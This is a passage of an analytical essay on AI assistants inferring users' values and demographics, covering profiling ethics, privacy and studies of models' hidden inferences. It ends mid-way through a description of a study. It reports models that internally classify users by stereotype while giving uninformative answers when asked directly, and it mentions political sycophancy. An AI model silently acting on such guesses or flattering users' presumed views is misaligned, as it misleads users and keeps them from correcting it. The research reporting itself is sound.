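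Facebook had assigned a political label to 51% of the users surveyed by Pew Research Center (2019). Of these, 73% said the label described their views accurately, though only 31% called it "very" accurate and 42% chose "somewhat". The other 27% said it was inaccurate.

Among people whom Facebook gave a political label, 36% of self-described moderates said it was inaccurate, compared with 25% of conservatives and 20% of liberals. Facebook labeled 29% of these people as moderate, so a missing category doesn't explain the difference. Moderates may be harder to classify because they like some pages that are popular with liberals and others that are popular with conservatives.

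Facebook also listed a "multicultural affinity" for 21% of users, mostly with African American or Hispanic culture. Of the labeled users, 39% said they did not belong to the group. Facebook said the label meant that a user's activity matched a culture, not that the user was a member, so the 39% is not quite an error rate. But 37% of the labeled users said they had no strong affinity with the group, so the label was often doubtful even by Facebook's definition.

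Hitlin and Rainie found that 78% of Facebook users who thought the site's list of their interests was inaccurate were uncomfortable with Facebook making the list, compared with 48% of those who thought it was accurate. The survey is old and concerns advertising, where a wrong label often leads to little more than an irrelevant ad. But an assistant's mistake about a user's religion could affect its advice on money, marriage or medical care.

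### What happens when a wrong guess is visible

Political campaigns also guess who people are and tailor messages to them. In *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity*, Hersh and Schaffner (2013) ran several survey experiments on what happens when a campaign guesses wrong. They invented a candidate for Congress called Williams, varied the group whose interests Williams promised to represent, and asked respondents to rate the candidate from 0 to 100.

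Latinos gave a candidate named Williams about the same rating whether Williams promised to represent Latinos or to work for the middle class. People who were not Latino rated Williams about 25 points lower when they saw the promise to represent Latinos, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Barack and Mitt, take note*. Hersh estimated that a quarter of the people whom campaigns target as Latino don't identify as Latino. A voter database listed Hersh, who is married and Jewish, as an unmarried Protestant.

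An early version of the work, *When Pandering is Not Persuasive* (2011), included one group that did respond. Born-again Christians rated a Republican about 23 points higher for promising to work for religious conservatives instead of the middle class. Other people rated the same Republican about 30 points lower. If a campaign sends this message to people it believes are born-again Christians, and a share p of them really are, it breaks even when:

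23 × p = 30 × (1 − p)

The campaign would need to be right about more than roughly 57% of the recipients. With the message for Latinos, even perfect targeting would have gained almost nothing.

An assistant's wrong guess would probably annoy people less than a mistargeted campaign promise. A politician who promises to work for one group may seem likely to neglect everyone else, while a suggestion about interest-free savings takes nothing from a user who doesn't want it. Williams also lost support because voters saw which group the candidate was addressing. If an assistant leaves out interest-bearing accounts without mentioning its guess, the user won't know to object, so the company loses little and the harm falls on the user.

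### Guesses that produce their own evidence

A wrong guess about people can go unnoticed if it changes the behavior that would have contradicted it. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) develops Kenneth Arrow's idea that employers' low expectations of a group can discourage its members from gaining skills. In its model, employers fill a demanding job using an imperfect test and their belief about how many members of each group have the skills.

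Suppose, with invented figures, that trained workers pass the test 20% of the time and get an unclear result 80% of the time. Untrained workers get an unclear result 40% of the time and fail 60% of the time. An employer gains as much from promoting a trained worker as it loses from promoting an untrained one, so it promotes someone with an unclear result only if that person is more likely than not to be trained.

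If employers believe that 60% of a group is trained, they think a worker with an unclear test result has a 75% chance of being trained, so they promote everyone who doesn't fail. Training then raises a worker's chance of promotion from 40% to 100%. If they believe that only 20% of another group is trained, they put that chance at 33% and promote only those who pass. Training then raises a worker's chance of promotion from zero to 20%.

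Now suppose that the cost of training varies evenly among workers, from nothing up to the full value of the promotion. Training is worthwhile for 60% of the first group and 20% of the second. The employers turn out to be right about both groups, even though the groups started out identical. Coate and Loury call such beliefs self-confirming, and write the condition as:

π = G(β(s(π)))

Here π is the share of a group that employers believe to be trained, s is the standard they set because of that belief, β is what a worker gains from training under that standard, and G is the share of workers whose training costs less than that gain. The belief is self-confirming when G equals π, which in the example happens at both 60% and 20%.

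A single employer can't change the result by treating the second group better, because workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet. Temporary pressure on all employers may not be enough either. In laboratory experiments by Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021), subsidies for hiring workers from the disadvantaged group almost eliminated discrimination, but it mostly returned when the subsidies ended, partly because employers' beliefs were slow to change.

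### Does this carry over to advice?

The mechanism applies only partly to an assistant's users. Workers in the model train less because training pays less, but users gain nothing by becoming more religious to match an assistant's guess. The guess can still change what they do. A user who hears only about interest-free accounts may open one, and that choice then looks like evidence of a religious objection to interest.

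An assistant can also collect misleading evidence without changing anyone's values. Suppose it offers the group of 1,000 only interest-free accounts. All 700 people who want one open one, 200 of the other 300 accept one anyway, and 100 go elsewhere. The company's records now contain 900 customers, all with interest-free accounts. Someone reading these records could conclude that the original guess was right about everyone, when it was right about only 70% of the group.

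Unlike the employers' beliefs in Coate and Loury's equilibrium, which are true, this belief is false, and it persists because the assistant never offers the choice that would contradict it.

Personalized answers can be narrow enough for this to happen. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how many useful options a model's answers included. GPT-5.4-mini scored 86.5 without personalization and 46.9 when it had a profile of the user. The loop would be complete only if the user's choices from the narrower list also fed back into the profile.

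A company that runs an assistant is better placed than an employer in the model to break the loop. It deals with the same users repeatedly and can see how they respond, so it could test a guess by sometimes including options that don't fit it. Coate and Loury similarly argue that a single employer that understood how its expectations affected its own workers would try different promotion standards to test its beliefs. Users who know what an assistant has assumed can also correct it far more easily than workers can correct an employer.

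### The people a default misreads

An assistant that made no guesses about users' values would avoid these errors, but its default answer would be wrong for other people. Suppose the group of 1,000 is part of a population of 10,000, and 5% of the other 9,000 people also hold the value. A default that ignores the value is wrong for 700 people in the group and 450 outside it, 1,150 in total. If the assistant assumes that everyone in the group holds the value and nobody else does, it is wrong about 300 people in the group and the same 450 outside it, 750 in total.

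The guess helps 700 people and harms 300 whom the default served well, so it reduces the number of errors by 400. Those 300, a minority within a minority, can reasonably object that they were better off when the assistant ignored their names. The 700 can reasonably reply that the default was never neutral towards them.

Models' default answers fit some people badly. When the models tested by Zhong and colleagues had no information about a respondent, their answers correlated with the respondent's own at 0.34 to 0.60 on average, depending on the model. The models' default answers also resembled one another, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.93, so a user badly served by one assistant might gain little by switching. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) notes that studies comparing models' opinions with survey answers have found that models represent some demographic groups better than others.

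In the savings case, the assistant can avoid choosing between the 700 and the 300 by adding a line about interest-free accounts to the ordinary list. If it adds the line for everyone, it also reaches the 450 people outside the group, but 8,850 people read a line they don't need. One extra line is a minor burden, but adding one for every religion, diet and political outlook would make the assistant's answers too long to be useful.

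## Can an accurate guess about someone's beliefs still wrong them?

Philosophers disagree about whether a correct guess about someone's beliefs can wrong them, and much depends on the evidence for the guess. A guess based on weak evidence is open to objection even when it is right. Strong evidence removes most of these objections, but it makes the privacy complaint more serious.

People whom an assistant misreads can complain that it got them wrong. *Differences that make a difference* imagines an ambitious young woman who has never considered leaving a job to raise children, and who tells an employer, "Don't judge me by my group!" An observant Muslim saver can't make the same complaint when an assistant guesses his religion from his name and suggests interest-free accounts, because the guess is correct. The same is true of a user who opposes abortion when an assistant correctly assumes that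 they also support gun rights. If the assistant wronged either user, it must be for some reason other than error.

### The case for generalizing

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defended judgments about groups in the book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*. According to Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004), Schauer thinks such judgments are sometimes appropriate and just, even though many people find them distasteful. Insurers use them to set drivers' premiums, and most people accept this.

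*A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001), a draft chapter of the book, begins with a real accident in Winthrop, Massachusetts, where a bus forced Betty Smith's car off the road one night in 1941. She couldn't identify the bus, but only one company was licensed to run buses on that route. The courts rejected her claim because she had no "direct" evidence that the bus belonged to that company. Schauer imagines that she had instead glimpsed the company's name through fog, without her glasses, from 300 feet away. A jury would almost certainly have heard that case, although her glimpse might have been much less reliable than the licensing evidence.

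Ignoring group statistics can also lead to mistakes. In an example that Schauer takes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 85% of a town's taxis are green and 15% are blue. A witness who is right 80% of the time says that the taxi in an accident was blue. The chance that it was really green is:

(0.85 × 0.2) / (0.85 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.8) = 0.17 / 0.29 ≈ 59%

Someone who trusted the witness and ignored the base rate would blame the wrong company more often than the right one.

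Schauer also argues that direct evidence depends on generalization. A blind passenger who recognizes a bus by its sound relies on the fact that most sounds of that kind have come from buses. Sight works the same way, though people notice it less. Individual and statistical evidence therefore differ more in degree than in kind.

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen gives a similar reply to people who object to statistical discrimination as such. If the saver had asked last week how to avoid earning interest, the assistant would have individual evidence of his values. But it would still be assuming that people who ask this usually object to interest, and some are students writing essays.

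This defense shows that a name can be real evidence and that an assistant loses accuracy by ignoring it, but not that every use of the evidence is acceptable. As Schauer points out, courts exclude some facts by general rule, such as a plaintiff's poverty, even when they might matter in a particular case. Similarly, someone can accept that a name is evidence of religion and still object to an assistant using it.

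### Sound statistics and unsound guesses

A statistic can be accurate and still mislead. Munton (2019), in *Beyond accuracy*, distinguishes a statistic's accuracy from its projectability, meaning whether one can extend it to new cases. People who believe a statistic usually also have some idea, often unspoken, of the circumstances in which it would continue to hold, and that idea can be wrong even when the statistic is accurate.

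For example, 53% of the Muslims in Gatehouse's survey had used an Islamic savings account. Some of them may have chosen it for its rate, as many non-Muslim customers apparently do. If so, the figure could change whenever rates did, and it would not be a stable measure of how Muslims regard interest. An assistant that recommended such an account "because of your faith" might be right about the saver's religion and which account he would choose, but wrong about his reason.

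*Inductive Reasoning Involving Social Kinds* (2023) makes a related point about policy. People who argue for racial profiling or affirmative action start with a statistic about the past and project it into the future before they recommend anything. That projection can fail, though it can look trivial next to the moral argument that follows. It would have failed, for example, if an assistant had applied the national link between income and voting to users in Connecticut.

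Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026), in *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence*, accept that all evidence relies on generalizations, but still argue that profiling proves less than it seems to. One of their examples is a 1994 case in which two Hmong brothers in Minneapolis faced drug charges after someone sent a package of drugs to their address. People of Hmong ancestry were 6% of the city's population but were involved in 95% of its smuggling cases. The usual rule for updating a probability is:

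new odds of guilt = likelihood ratio × old odds of guilt

The likelihood ratio measures how much more common the evidence is among the guilty than among the innocent. Here it would be roughly 95 / 6, or about 16. If the package alone put the probability of guilt at 50%, the brothers' ancestry would seem to raise it above 90%.

Di Bello and colleagues reply that the 95% describes smuggling in general, and the trial concerned one shipment. Crimes of the same type differ in place, time and method, and the share of offenders who fit a profile may differ with them. The overall figure is an average across all these circumstances:

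P(profile | crime of this type) = Σ P(profile | crime of this type, circumstances) × P(circumstances | crime of this type)

Di Bello and colleagues argue that nobody can say how strongly ancestry bears on the shipment without reason to think the shipment was typical. They compare this to relying on an eyewitness without knowing how far away the witness stood or how good the light was. One could object that an average is still the best estimate for someone who knows nothing more, and that insurers use averages this way for new drivers. Di Bello and colleagues think we should admit that we can't tell whether the evidence counts at all.

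Their objection is weaker against a guess about values, because whether someone is religious or conservative is a lasting fact about them, unlike a single act at a particular time and place. Di Bello and colleagues make a similar allowance for bail hearings, where judges estimate whether a defendant will commit any further offense and people object less to group statistics.

The objection does apply when an assistant guesses why a user sent a particular message. The assistant might correctly infer that a user is Catholic and then assume that her question about contraception comes from a moral concern. But her religion is weak evidence of why she asked, since she may be a nurse or want to know about side effects.

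Di Bello and colleagues also distinguish precautions from accusations. Becoming more alert in a high-crime area is a precaution. Someone who has just been robbed and picks out one of two bystanders by ethnicity is making an accusation without any evidence about that robbery. Adding a line about interest-free accounts resembles the precaution, while telling a user what they must have meant, because of who they are, is closer to the accusation.

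### How much evidence a guess needs

Some philosophers think a belief requires more evidence when a mistake would be morally serious, a view called moral encroachment. Bolinger, in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, considers someone who concludes that Jones is a janitor because most Salvadoreans at the school are janitors. Bolinger argues that even if this is very probable, the person shouldn't accept it unless their justification is strong enough given how bad it would be to be wrong. Accepting it means no longer allowing for the possibility that Jones is a teacher. Such inferences also tend to expose members of the same groups to repeated risk of error.

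A simple calculation, which is not Bolinger's own, shows how the required evidence depends on what an assistant does. If a right guess brings a benefit b and a wrong one a cost c, acting on a guess with probability p is worthwhile when:

p × b > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (b + c)

Suppose that an extra line about interest-free accounts benefits a saver who wants one by 10 units and harms a saver who doesn't by 1. The assistant should add the line if the chance that the user wants such an account is above 1/11, or about 9%. Removing all other accounts might benefit an observant user by 1, by sparing them a little reading, and harm another user by 10, by hiding the account that suits them best. The assistant would then need to be about 91% sure that the user is observant. In the earlier example with invented figures, a name raised the chance that a user held some value to 54%, which would be well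 above the threshold for adding the line but far below the one for removing the other accounts.

If an assistant removed them anyway and the saver happened to be observant, it would have taken an unjustified risk that turned out well, like a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The driver acted wrongly, but it is less clear that the driver wronged the pedestrian who crossed safely a minute later. Similarly, Bolinger's account explains what is wrong with the reasoning behind a lucky guess, but it may not show that the guess wronged someone who benefited from it.

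In *Probabilistic Knowledge*, the philosopher Sarah Moss extends the demand for good evidence to probabilities. Moss argues that a partial belief, such as being 80% confident of something, can amount to knowledge or fall short of it, just as a full belief can. Moss also proposes a moral rule that people forming an opinion about someone should keep in mind that the person may be an exception to the statistics. Even a very high statistic can't rule that out, so someone who relies on it alone lacks knowledge even when the guess is right. Critics doubt that there is such a rule, and much of the theory's account of profiling depends on it.

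Moral stakes can make a belief easier to justify, and *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* describes racial generalizations for which they do. An assistant could face something similar if a user with diabetes and a common Muslim name asked during Ramadan when to take their tablets. If the user is fasting, advice that assumes regular meals could be dangerous, so even weak evidence is a good reason to mention fasting. The assistant can mention it without concluding that the user is fasting.

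### Whether the belief itself can wrong someone

In these accounts, the fault lies in the reasoning or in what follows from it. In *Doxastic Wronging*, Basu and Schroeder (2018) make the stronger claim that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about.

In Basu and Schroeder's main example, someone with a long history of drinking has been sober for eight months. At a reception, another guest spills wine on their sleeve. When they get home, their spouse smells the wine and believes they have been drinking again. The belief is understandable, but it hurts. Basu and Schroeder think the spouse owes an apology, and that apologizing only for not checking first, or for letting the belief show, would be unsatisfying if the spouse went on believing it.

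One objection to the idea that beliefs can wrong people is that we don't control what we believe. A tornado that destroys your house doesn't wrong you, because the weather determines its path, and evidence may determine beliefs in much the same way. Basu and Schroeder answer that evidence leaves people some freedom in what they conclude. When several people see the same dark shapes in the sky, one may conclude that there are birds, another that there are jackdaws, and a third, who is looking for a taxi, may conclude nothing. People can also demand more evidence for a conclusion they don't want to reach, as tobacco companies did with the research on lung cancer.

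The other objection is that someone can hardly apologize for a belief while maintaining that they had every reason to hold it. Basu and Schroeder accept this, and conclude that a fully justified belief never wrongs anyone. But some of the best examples of wrongful beliefs seem to have good evidence behind them. At an elite club in Washington where nearly all the members were white and nearly all the staff were Black, a member mistook John Hope Franklin, a Black member, for staff. Basu and Schroeder explain such cases by arguing that a belief needs more evidence when the moral considerations against it are stronger. On their view, the other member had enough evidence for an ordinary belief, but not for that one.

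On this view, whether the assistant wrongs the saver by believing he is an observant Muslim depends on its evidence. If he told the assistant last week that he avoids interest for religious reasons, the belief is justified and can't wrong him. A belief based only on his name might wrong him even though it is true, but only if there is some moral consideration against holding it. Believing that a man is an observant Muslim is not an insult, though the moral consideration might be stronger where people suspect Muslims of disloyalty.

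But the beliefs about the drinker and Franklin were both false. Schroeder (2018), in *When Beliefs Wrong*, argues that a belief wrongs someone only if it is false and diminishes them. On this view, a correct guess about someone's religion or politics never wrongs them just by being held, however poor the evidence. If the drinker had in fact been drinking, the spouse would owe no apology for believing it.

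Basu's dissertation, *Beliefs That Wrong* (2018), gives a harder case. A waiter named Spencer insists that the evidence supports believing a Black diner will tip poorly. Even if the diner does tip poorly, many people would think Spencer had treated the diner badly, and Schroeder's account would have to explain this by something other than the belief, such as how Spencer served the table.

*There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* argues, in reply to Basu and Schroeder, that beliefs don't wrong anyone, though it doesn't rule out some related ideas. One alternative, which Basu and Schroeder consider and reject, is that the wrong lies in what someone did before or after forming the belief. This alternative covers most of what an assistant's users have reason to care about. They can object to the evidence the assistant collected and to the accounts it left out of its answer, whether or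 not the belief itself also wronged them.

### Treating people as individuals

The Muslim saver might still object that the assistant treated him as a representative of a group. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, argues that this complaint is about respect for people as autonomous, not about generalization, since everyone generalizes. On his account, this respect requires giving weight to how people have used their autonomy to shape their own lives.

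Eidelson's *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* examines how the US Supreme Court has used the idea of treating people as individuals, often in cases about guessing people's views. Prosecutors may not exclude jurors on the assumption that they will favor a defendant of their own race. In a case about voting districts, the Court condemned the assumption that voters of one race "think alike". These objections apply even when the guess is correct, so a prosecutor who was right about a particular juror would still have broken the rule.

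Eidelson thinks the Court goes too far, arguing that racial inferences need not be disrespectful and that respect can sometimes require them. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor objected to a policy that favored minority-owned broadcasters because she thought it assumed that race "determines" how people think. But Eidelson points out that the policy needed only a correlation between the owners' race and what they broadcast, and someone can use a correlation without believing that race produces a person's opinions.

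Respect also depends partly on convention. Eidelson compares a person who wears blackface out of racial contempt with one who wears it thoughtlessly as a costume. The second person is still at fault for ignoring what the act has come to mean and whom it hurts. Eidelson suggests that when a useful practice is disrespectful only by convention, it may be better to change its meaning than to give it up. If an assistant mentioned interest-free accounts to everyone who asked about savings, the suggestion would no longer imply that the user is thought to be Muslim, but most of those people wouldn't need it, as the earlier example showed.

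### What is special about values

A view on abortion, unlike age or birthplace, is often a conclusion the person reached, because people hold values for reasons and can change them when they find better ones. So a guess about someone's values predicts the result of their own thinking.

Suppose a woman in Texas has spent years working out why she opposes abortion. An assistant guesses her view from her state and her probable religion. The guess is correct, but the assistant would have made the same one about a neighbor who had never thought about the question. She may feel that the assistant has treated her reasons as irrelevant, as if her view simply followed from where she lives.

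Her complaint is strong if the assistant treats her opinion as a fixed effect of where she lives. It might then respond to her upbringing instead of her arguments, or assume that she couldn't change her mind. The complaint is weaker if the assistant treats her address only as something correlated with her opinion. A pollster who reports what most Texan Catholics think about abortion doesn't deny that they have reasons. People also often predict their friends' opinions, and a good prediction can show that they understand how a friend thinks.

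The difference is the evidence behind the prediction. A user who joined a church as an adult, or asked for help with a letter against assisted dying, has made a choice that expresses their values. An assistant that guesses from such choices gives weight to something the user did. This is more respectful than guessing from demographics, and it usually predicts opinions better.

However, the line between chosen and inherited traits is blurred. Many people stay in the religion they were born into without ever making a decision, while others return to it after years of doubt, and both may have the same name and attend the same mosque. Choosing an affiliation also doesn't commit someone to all its doctrines. Many US Catholics, for example, support legal abortion. People also change their minds, so an assistant that relies on a letter from ten years ago may give more weight to the user's past views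 than to their current ones.

Eidelson's requirement is easier to meet when an assistant knows little. If it has only the saver's name, it hasn't disregarded any of his choices, because it has no record of them. If he has already asked it several careful questions about religious finance and it still relies on his name, it neglects the best evidence of what he thinks. He has a stronger complaint in the second case, even if the assistant reaches the same correct conclusion in both.

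### Privacy

Better evidence answers many of these objections. It makes a privacy complaint worse, because an assistant with better evidence learns more about the user.

Rumbold and Wilson, in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, begin with Radar, an app launched in 2014 by the suicide-prevention charity Samaritans. People who signed up received an alert when someone they followed on Twitter seemed distressed or suicidal. The app read only public tweets, but it drew conclusions that the people who wrote them hadn't announced and might not have wanted their followers to receive. Rumbold and Wilson hold that someone can violate a person's right to privacy by taking or spreading information that the person has made public, or that follows from what they have made public.

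A correct guess about someone's politics can raise the same problem. When GPT-4o guessed Reddit users' party from their comments on other subjects, anyone could read those comments, but the users may have avoided politics on purpose. On Rumbold and Wilson's view, the users' choice to post the comments doesn't settle whether others may infer their party from them.

Some philosophers reply that people who reason from information they obtained legitimately have taken nothing from anyone. They can admit that the user has less privacy afterwards and still deny that anyone violated a right. Conversely, Munch argues in *Why the NSA didn’t diminish your privacy* that the US National Security Agency might have violated people's right to privacy without reducing their privacy. On a common view, people lose privacy when someone learns facts about them, for example by reading their diary. A similar question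 arises when an assistant infers a user's religion and no human ever sees the result.

Munch also argues that if looking into someone's private safe with an X-ray device violates their rights, then using predictive technology to infer the contents from statistical evidence may do so too, provided the two methods give roughly equally strong evidence. That condition excludes many guesses, such as one based on a name that makes a value 54% likely. Years of conversations and emails, however, might provide evidence nearly as strong as an X-ray. If Munch is right, users have the strongest complaint about the guesses that are most likely to be correct.

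This creates a difficulty for Basu and Schroeder, who hold that a fully justified belief never wrongs anyone. If privacy were a right that others not know certain things, knowing those things could itself wrong someone. They reply that privacy can't be a right of that kind. If the internet were full of fake nude photos of a celebrity, nobody could learn anything for certain from a real one, but stealing and publishing it would still be wrong. The reply is persuasive about the photos, but less so about someone who reads the saver's diary and now has excellent evidence of his religion. Basu and Schroeder would have to say that the reading wronged him but the resulting belief did not.

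A right against all inference would also be hard to respect. Munch and Mainz, in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, discuss how information people share about themselves helps others learn about third parties. The saver can keep his religion to himself, but the Muslims who answered Gatehouse's survey have already supplied some of the data behind the base rate. They did nothing wrong by answering, and he could not have stopped them.

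Munch has since proposed an "inquiry account", which ties the right to privacy to inquiring into someone's affairs. *Inquiry, the Alignment Challenge, the Risk View, and the Right to Privacy* argues that philosophers should reject this account. The dispute matters for language models because they can infer a user's religion as a by-product of predicting text, without anyone having asked. If the right to privacy depends on inquiry, such an inference is easier to defend than instructing a chatbot to draw personal facts out of its users, as Staab and colleagues did.

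### From human believers to software

Most of these arguments are about people, who form beliefs, owe apologies and live with one another. In *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, Basu (2021) bases doxastic wronging on the role beliefs play in human relationships. The spouse's belief hurts because it comes from the spouse. Few users have a comparable relationship with an assistant that suggests a savings account, so this explanation applies poorly to assistants, even if it is right about human beliefs.

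An assistant may also have only a probability where a person would have a belief. Critics of doxastic wronging argue that if beliefs can wrong people, probabilities should be able to as well, and morality would then constantly conflict with following the evidence. *Belief, blame, and inquiry* (2023) answers that forming a belief closes an inquiry, whereas updating a probability does not. It also argues that belief has a special connection with blame.

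The point about inquiry is useful here even if software has no beliefs. A system can keep the question open by estimating a 54% chance that a user is Muslim and revising that estimate with every message. If it instead saves "User is Muslim" to its memory, the question is closed for practical purposes, because a model that reads the note later has neither the probability nor the evidence. The point about blame matters less, because an assistant that recommends an account isn't blaming anyone.

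If Moss is right that partial beliefs can fall short of knowledge, a company can't defend a guess about someone's religion just by saying that its system was never certain. Bolinger's question of whether the evidence justifies ruling out the alternatives also applies to an assistant's actions. An assistant that shows a user only interest-free accounts has in effect ruled out the possibility that the user wants another kind, whatever probability it assigned to that possibility.

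Schauer's discussion of the law suggests how an assistant can often avoid this. In a puzzle by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, a rodeo has 1,000 spectators but has sold only 499 tickets, so each spectator is 50.1% likely to have sneaked in. A court must hold a spectator liable for the whole price or for nothing, but a statistician might charge everyone about half. An assistant can usually act more like the statistician by giving a weak guess one line in a longer answer.

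It can't do so when the answer is a single word, like the "Yes" that Grok sometimes gave opponents of abortion who asked about free access to guns. A guess that they favored gun rights would have been correct for many of them, but that would not have been a reason to answer "Yes".

Eidelson's disrespect by convention is one of the easiest ideas to apply to software because it doesn't require contempt. A company can be at fault for ignoring what its assistant's guesses mean to the people who receive them, just as the thoughtless partygoer was at fault for the costume.

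## What does a user lose when values are guessed before they are stated?

When an assistant silently guesses a user's values, the user can lose control over how they present themselves, the chance to work out what they think, and the ability to correct the system. The evidence is strongest for the last of these. In experiments, some models partly lost track of what users had said about themselves, or followed a description of the user's group instead of the user's own opinion. The evidence for the other two is weaker, and many people who see what a chatbot has inferred about them don't mind.

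### Choosing what to reveal

People tell different audiences different things about themselves. The Muslim saver may talk freely about his religion with friends and never mention it to his bank. If he raises it with the assistant, he chooses the moment and the words, and he can add that he cares about avoiding interest but is relaxed about other rules. If the assistant guesses from his name, it assigns him a religion and a degree of observance without his say.

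People often guess each other's values, but they also often reveal their guesses. If a bank clerk assumes that a customer is devout, the customer may notice this from a remark and correct him. If an AI system makes the same guess and leaves some accounts off a list, the customer sees no such clue. He can't object to a guess he doesn't know about, and he can't easily prevent it, because users are bad at predicting what their words reveal.

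In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short texts from which a language model could infer one of eight facts about the writer, such as age, income or place of birth. Participants identified the fact only slightly more often than chance. The researchers then told them the answer and asked them to rewrite the text to hide it, which worked 28% of the time. Most people paraphrased, which was less effective than any other method, while making the text vaguer worked better. The texts were synthetic and none of the eight facts was a value, but there is little reason to think people would more easily foresee a guess about their politics.

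In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) studied how much people mind such guesses. They built a tool that read a person's ChatGPT history and inferred things the person had never stated. Eighteen regular users rated 215 of these inferences. Each user chose about half of the inferences they rated, and the tool added the ones it scored as most sensitive. Comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5, and people reported much more interest than distress.

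Even so, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Some inferences were wrong, as when someone pasted in a job advertisement and the tool treated details in it as facts about that person. Others were right but unwelcome. One participant used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no need for it to remember anything about family or emotions. Twelve participants objected to information from one part of life turning up in another, which Monteiro and colleagues call context collapse.

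People were less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them (average comfort 1.74, 23 inferences) than with intrusive ones they expected (3.17, 12 inferences). The groups were small, but this suggests that people would tolerate more if they knew what to expect. The study can't show how users feel about guesses they never see, and people willing to run such a tool on their chats may care less about privacy than most.

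### Working out what one thinks

Many people have no settled view on a question until they have to answer it. Suppose two users ask what to do about a parent who can no longer live alone. The assistant guesses from their names and languages that one puts family duty first and the other values independence. It tells the first how to adapt a spare room and gives the second a list of care homes. Both may be happy with the advice, but the assistant decided the hard question of what they owe a parent before they had thought about it.

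Even if the guess is right, and each user would have reached the same conclusion alone, they still miss the reasoning, which might have shown them what they would regret or what they needed to discuss with a brother or sister. A guess does less damage when the assistant states it. If the assistant writes that it has assumed the parent should move in, the user has a reason to ask whether they want that.

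This loss is easy to exaggerate. Most requests raise no question worth much thought. People can reflect without an assistant's help, and they don't accept whatever advice they get. *Tailored to you* describes an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when its justifications were poor. Users are probably less protected when the assistant has guessed their values well, because it can then offer justifications they already find convincing.

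Direct evidence is scarce. *Tailored to you* reports a trial in which 992 people talked with a language model about relationships every day for five days. Some used a model with no information about them, and the rest used one that drew on their earlier chats or on a questionnaire. How close people felt to the model and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on personalization, but personalization affected how much they disclosed and how receptive they were to advice. However, these models used information that people had provided, and the trial didn't measure whether anyone thought less about their own values.

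Seeing a guess can also help people reflect, and they lose that benefit when the guess isn't shown to them. One participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues compared the list of inferences to a journal because it brought out patterns the participant had not noticed in the original chats.

### What a correction requires

To correct a guess, a user has to notice it and say what is wrong, and the system then has to keep relying on the user's statement over its own guess. Users rarely notice a guess that the system doesn't disclose. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study could say which inferences they wanted to correct only because the tool had listed them.

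Correcting the model may not be enough. Google's Gemini, for example, might still recommend a steakhouse a week after a user corrects it. Researchers have tested this by having simulated users state something about themselves, then giving the model evidence that suggests the opposite.

### Stated identities and stereotyped topics

Neplenbroek and colleagues generated 14,000 conversations from templates and ran them with three small open models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. The simulated users belonged to 13 groups: four age bands, three genders, four racial groups, and high and low socioeconomic status. Each user began with a greeting that either named their group or did not reveal it, then asked for six pieces of advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The topics were neutral in some conversations, such as bread or watching movies, and matched a stereotype in others, such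 as miso soup for Asian people or beer for men.

To see what the models inferred about the user, the researchers added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the race of this user is", and trained probes on the models' activations at that point. They trained the probes only on greetings, with "no information" as a possible result. This avoids the role-played clues that weakened the evidence from Llama2Chat-13B. They also asked the models directly, with questions such as "What is my race?", and indirectly, for example by requesting a story about the user at a festival from their culture.

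Even when users revealed nothing about themselves, stereotyped topics changed what the models inferred about them. After six stereotypically Asian topics, the probe classified Gemma's users as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. In one festival story, Llama surrounded the user with Korean street food and K-pop. Yet when users asked directly, the models named the stereotyped group in at most about 2% of answers, so users usually couldn't find out what the model had assumed by asking.

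Naming a group at the start helped, but the probe still sometimes classified users as belonging to a different one. When users told Gemma they were Black and then raised stereotypically Hispanic topics, the probe classified them as Hispanic 74.2% of the time and as Black 23.9% of the time. After neutral topics, it classified almost all of them as Black. For Llama, the probe's classification matched the stated race in over 99% of the same conversations. Stereotypical topics did affect gender classifications for all three models, however. When a woman raised stereotypically male topics with Llama, the probe classified her as a man 38.6% of the time.

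The models' visible answers changed less than the probes' results. Only Gemma consistently mentioned the stereotyped gender more often after a clash, in 8% to 26% of its answers to indirect questions. Its answers to direct questions became less informative. When users who had said they were Black asked what their race was, Gemma answered correctly 72% of the time after neutral topics but only 18% of the time after stereotypically Hispanic ones. It never called these users only Hispanic, so a user would have seen an unhelpful answer and no sign of a competing guess.

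Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to repair the models by shifting their activations. Shifting them towards the group that the user had named worked well. That group became the most likely ending to the unfinished sentence in more than 77% of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. For users who had revealed nothing, the researchers shifted the activations towards "no information". This generally failed, and the models' indirect answers mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. Correcting these models was therefore easier than preventing them from guessing, but correction is of little use to users who don't know there is anything to correct.

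The experiment concerned demographic groups, not values, and newer models may behave differently. Few people mention six stereotypes in a row. The probe had to choose one race, although someone can be both Black and Hispanic. Oddly, it also tended to classify Gemma's users as children even after neutral topics. The exact percentages are doubtful, but the contrast between neutral and stereotyped topics is large enough to show that a user's own statement can lose influence.

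### A political identity against a stated opinion

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested a similar conflict in politics. They had GPT-4.1 write 450 dilemmas about the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy, and turn each into a short news item with evidence for both sides. In one item, a city raises its minimum wage. Low-paid workers then earn 20% more per hour, but 12% of small businesses move to cheaper areas. Thirteen models then commented on each item.

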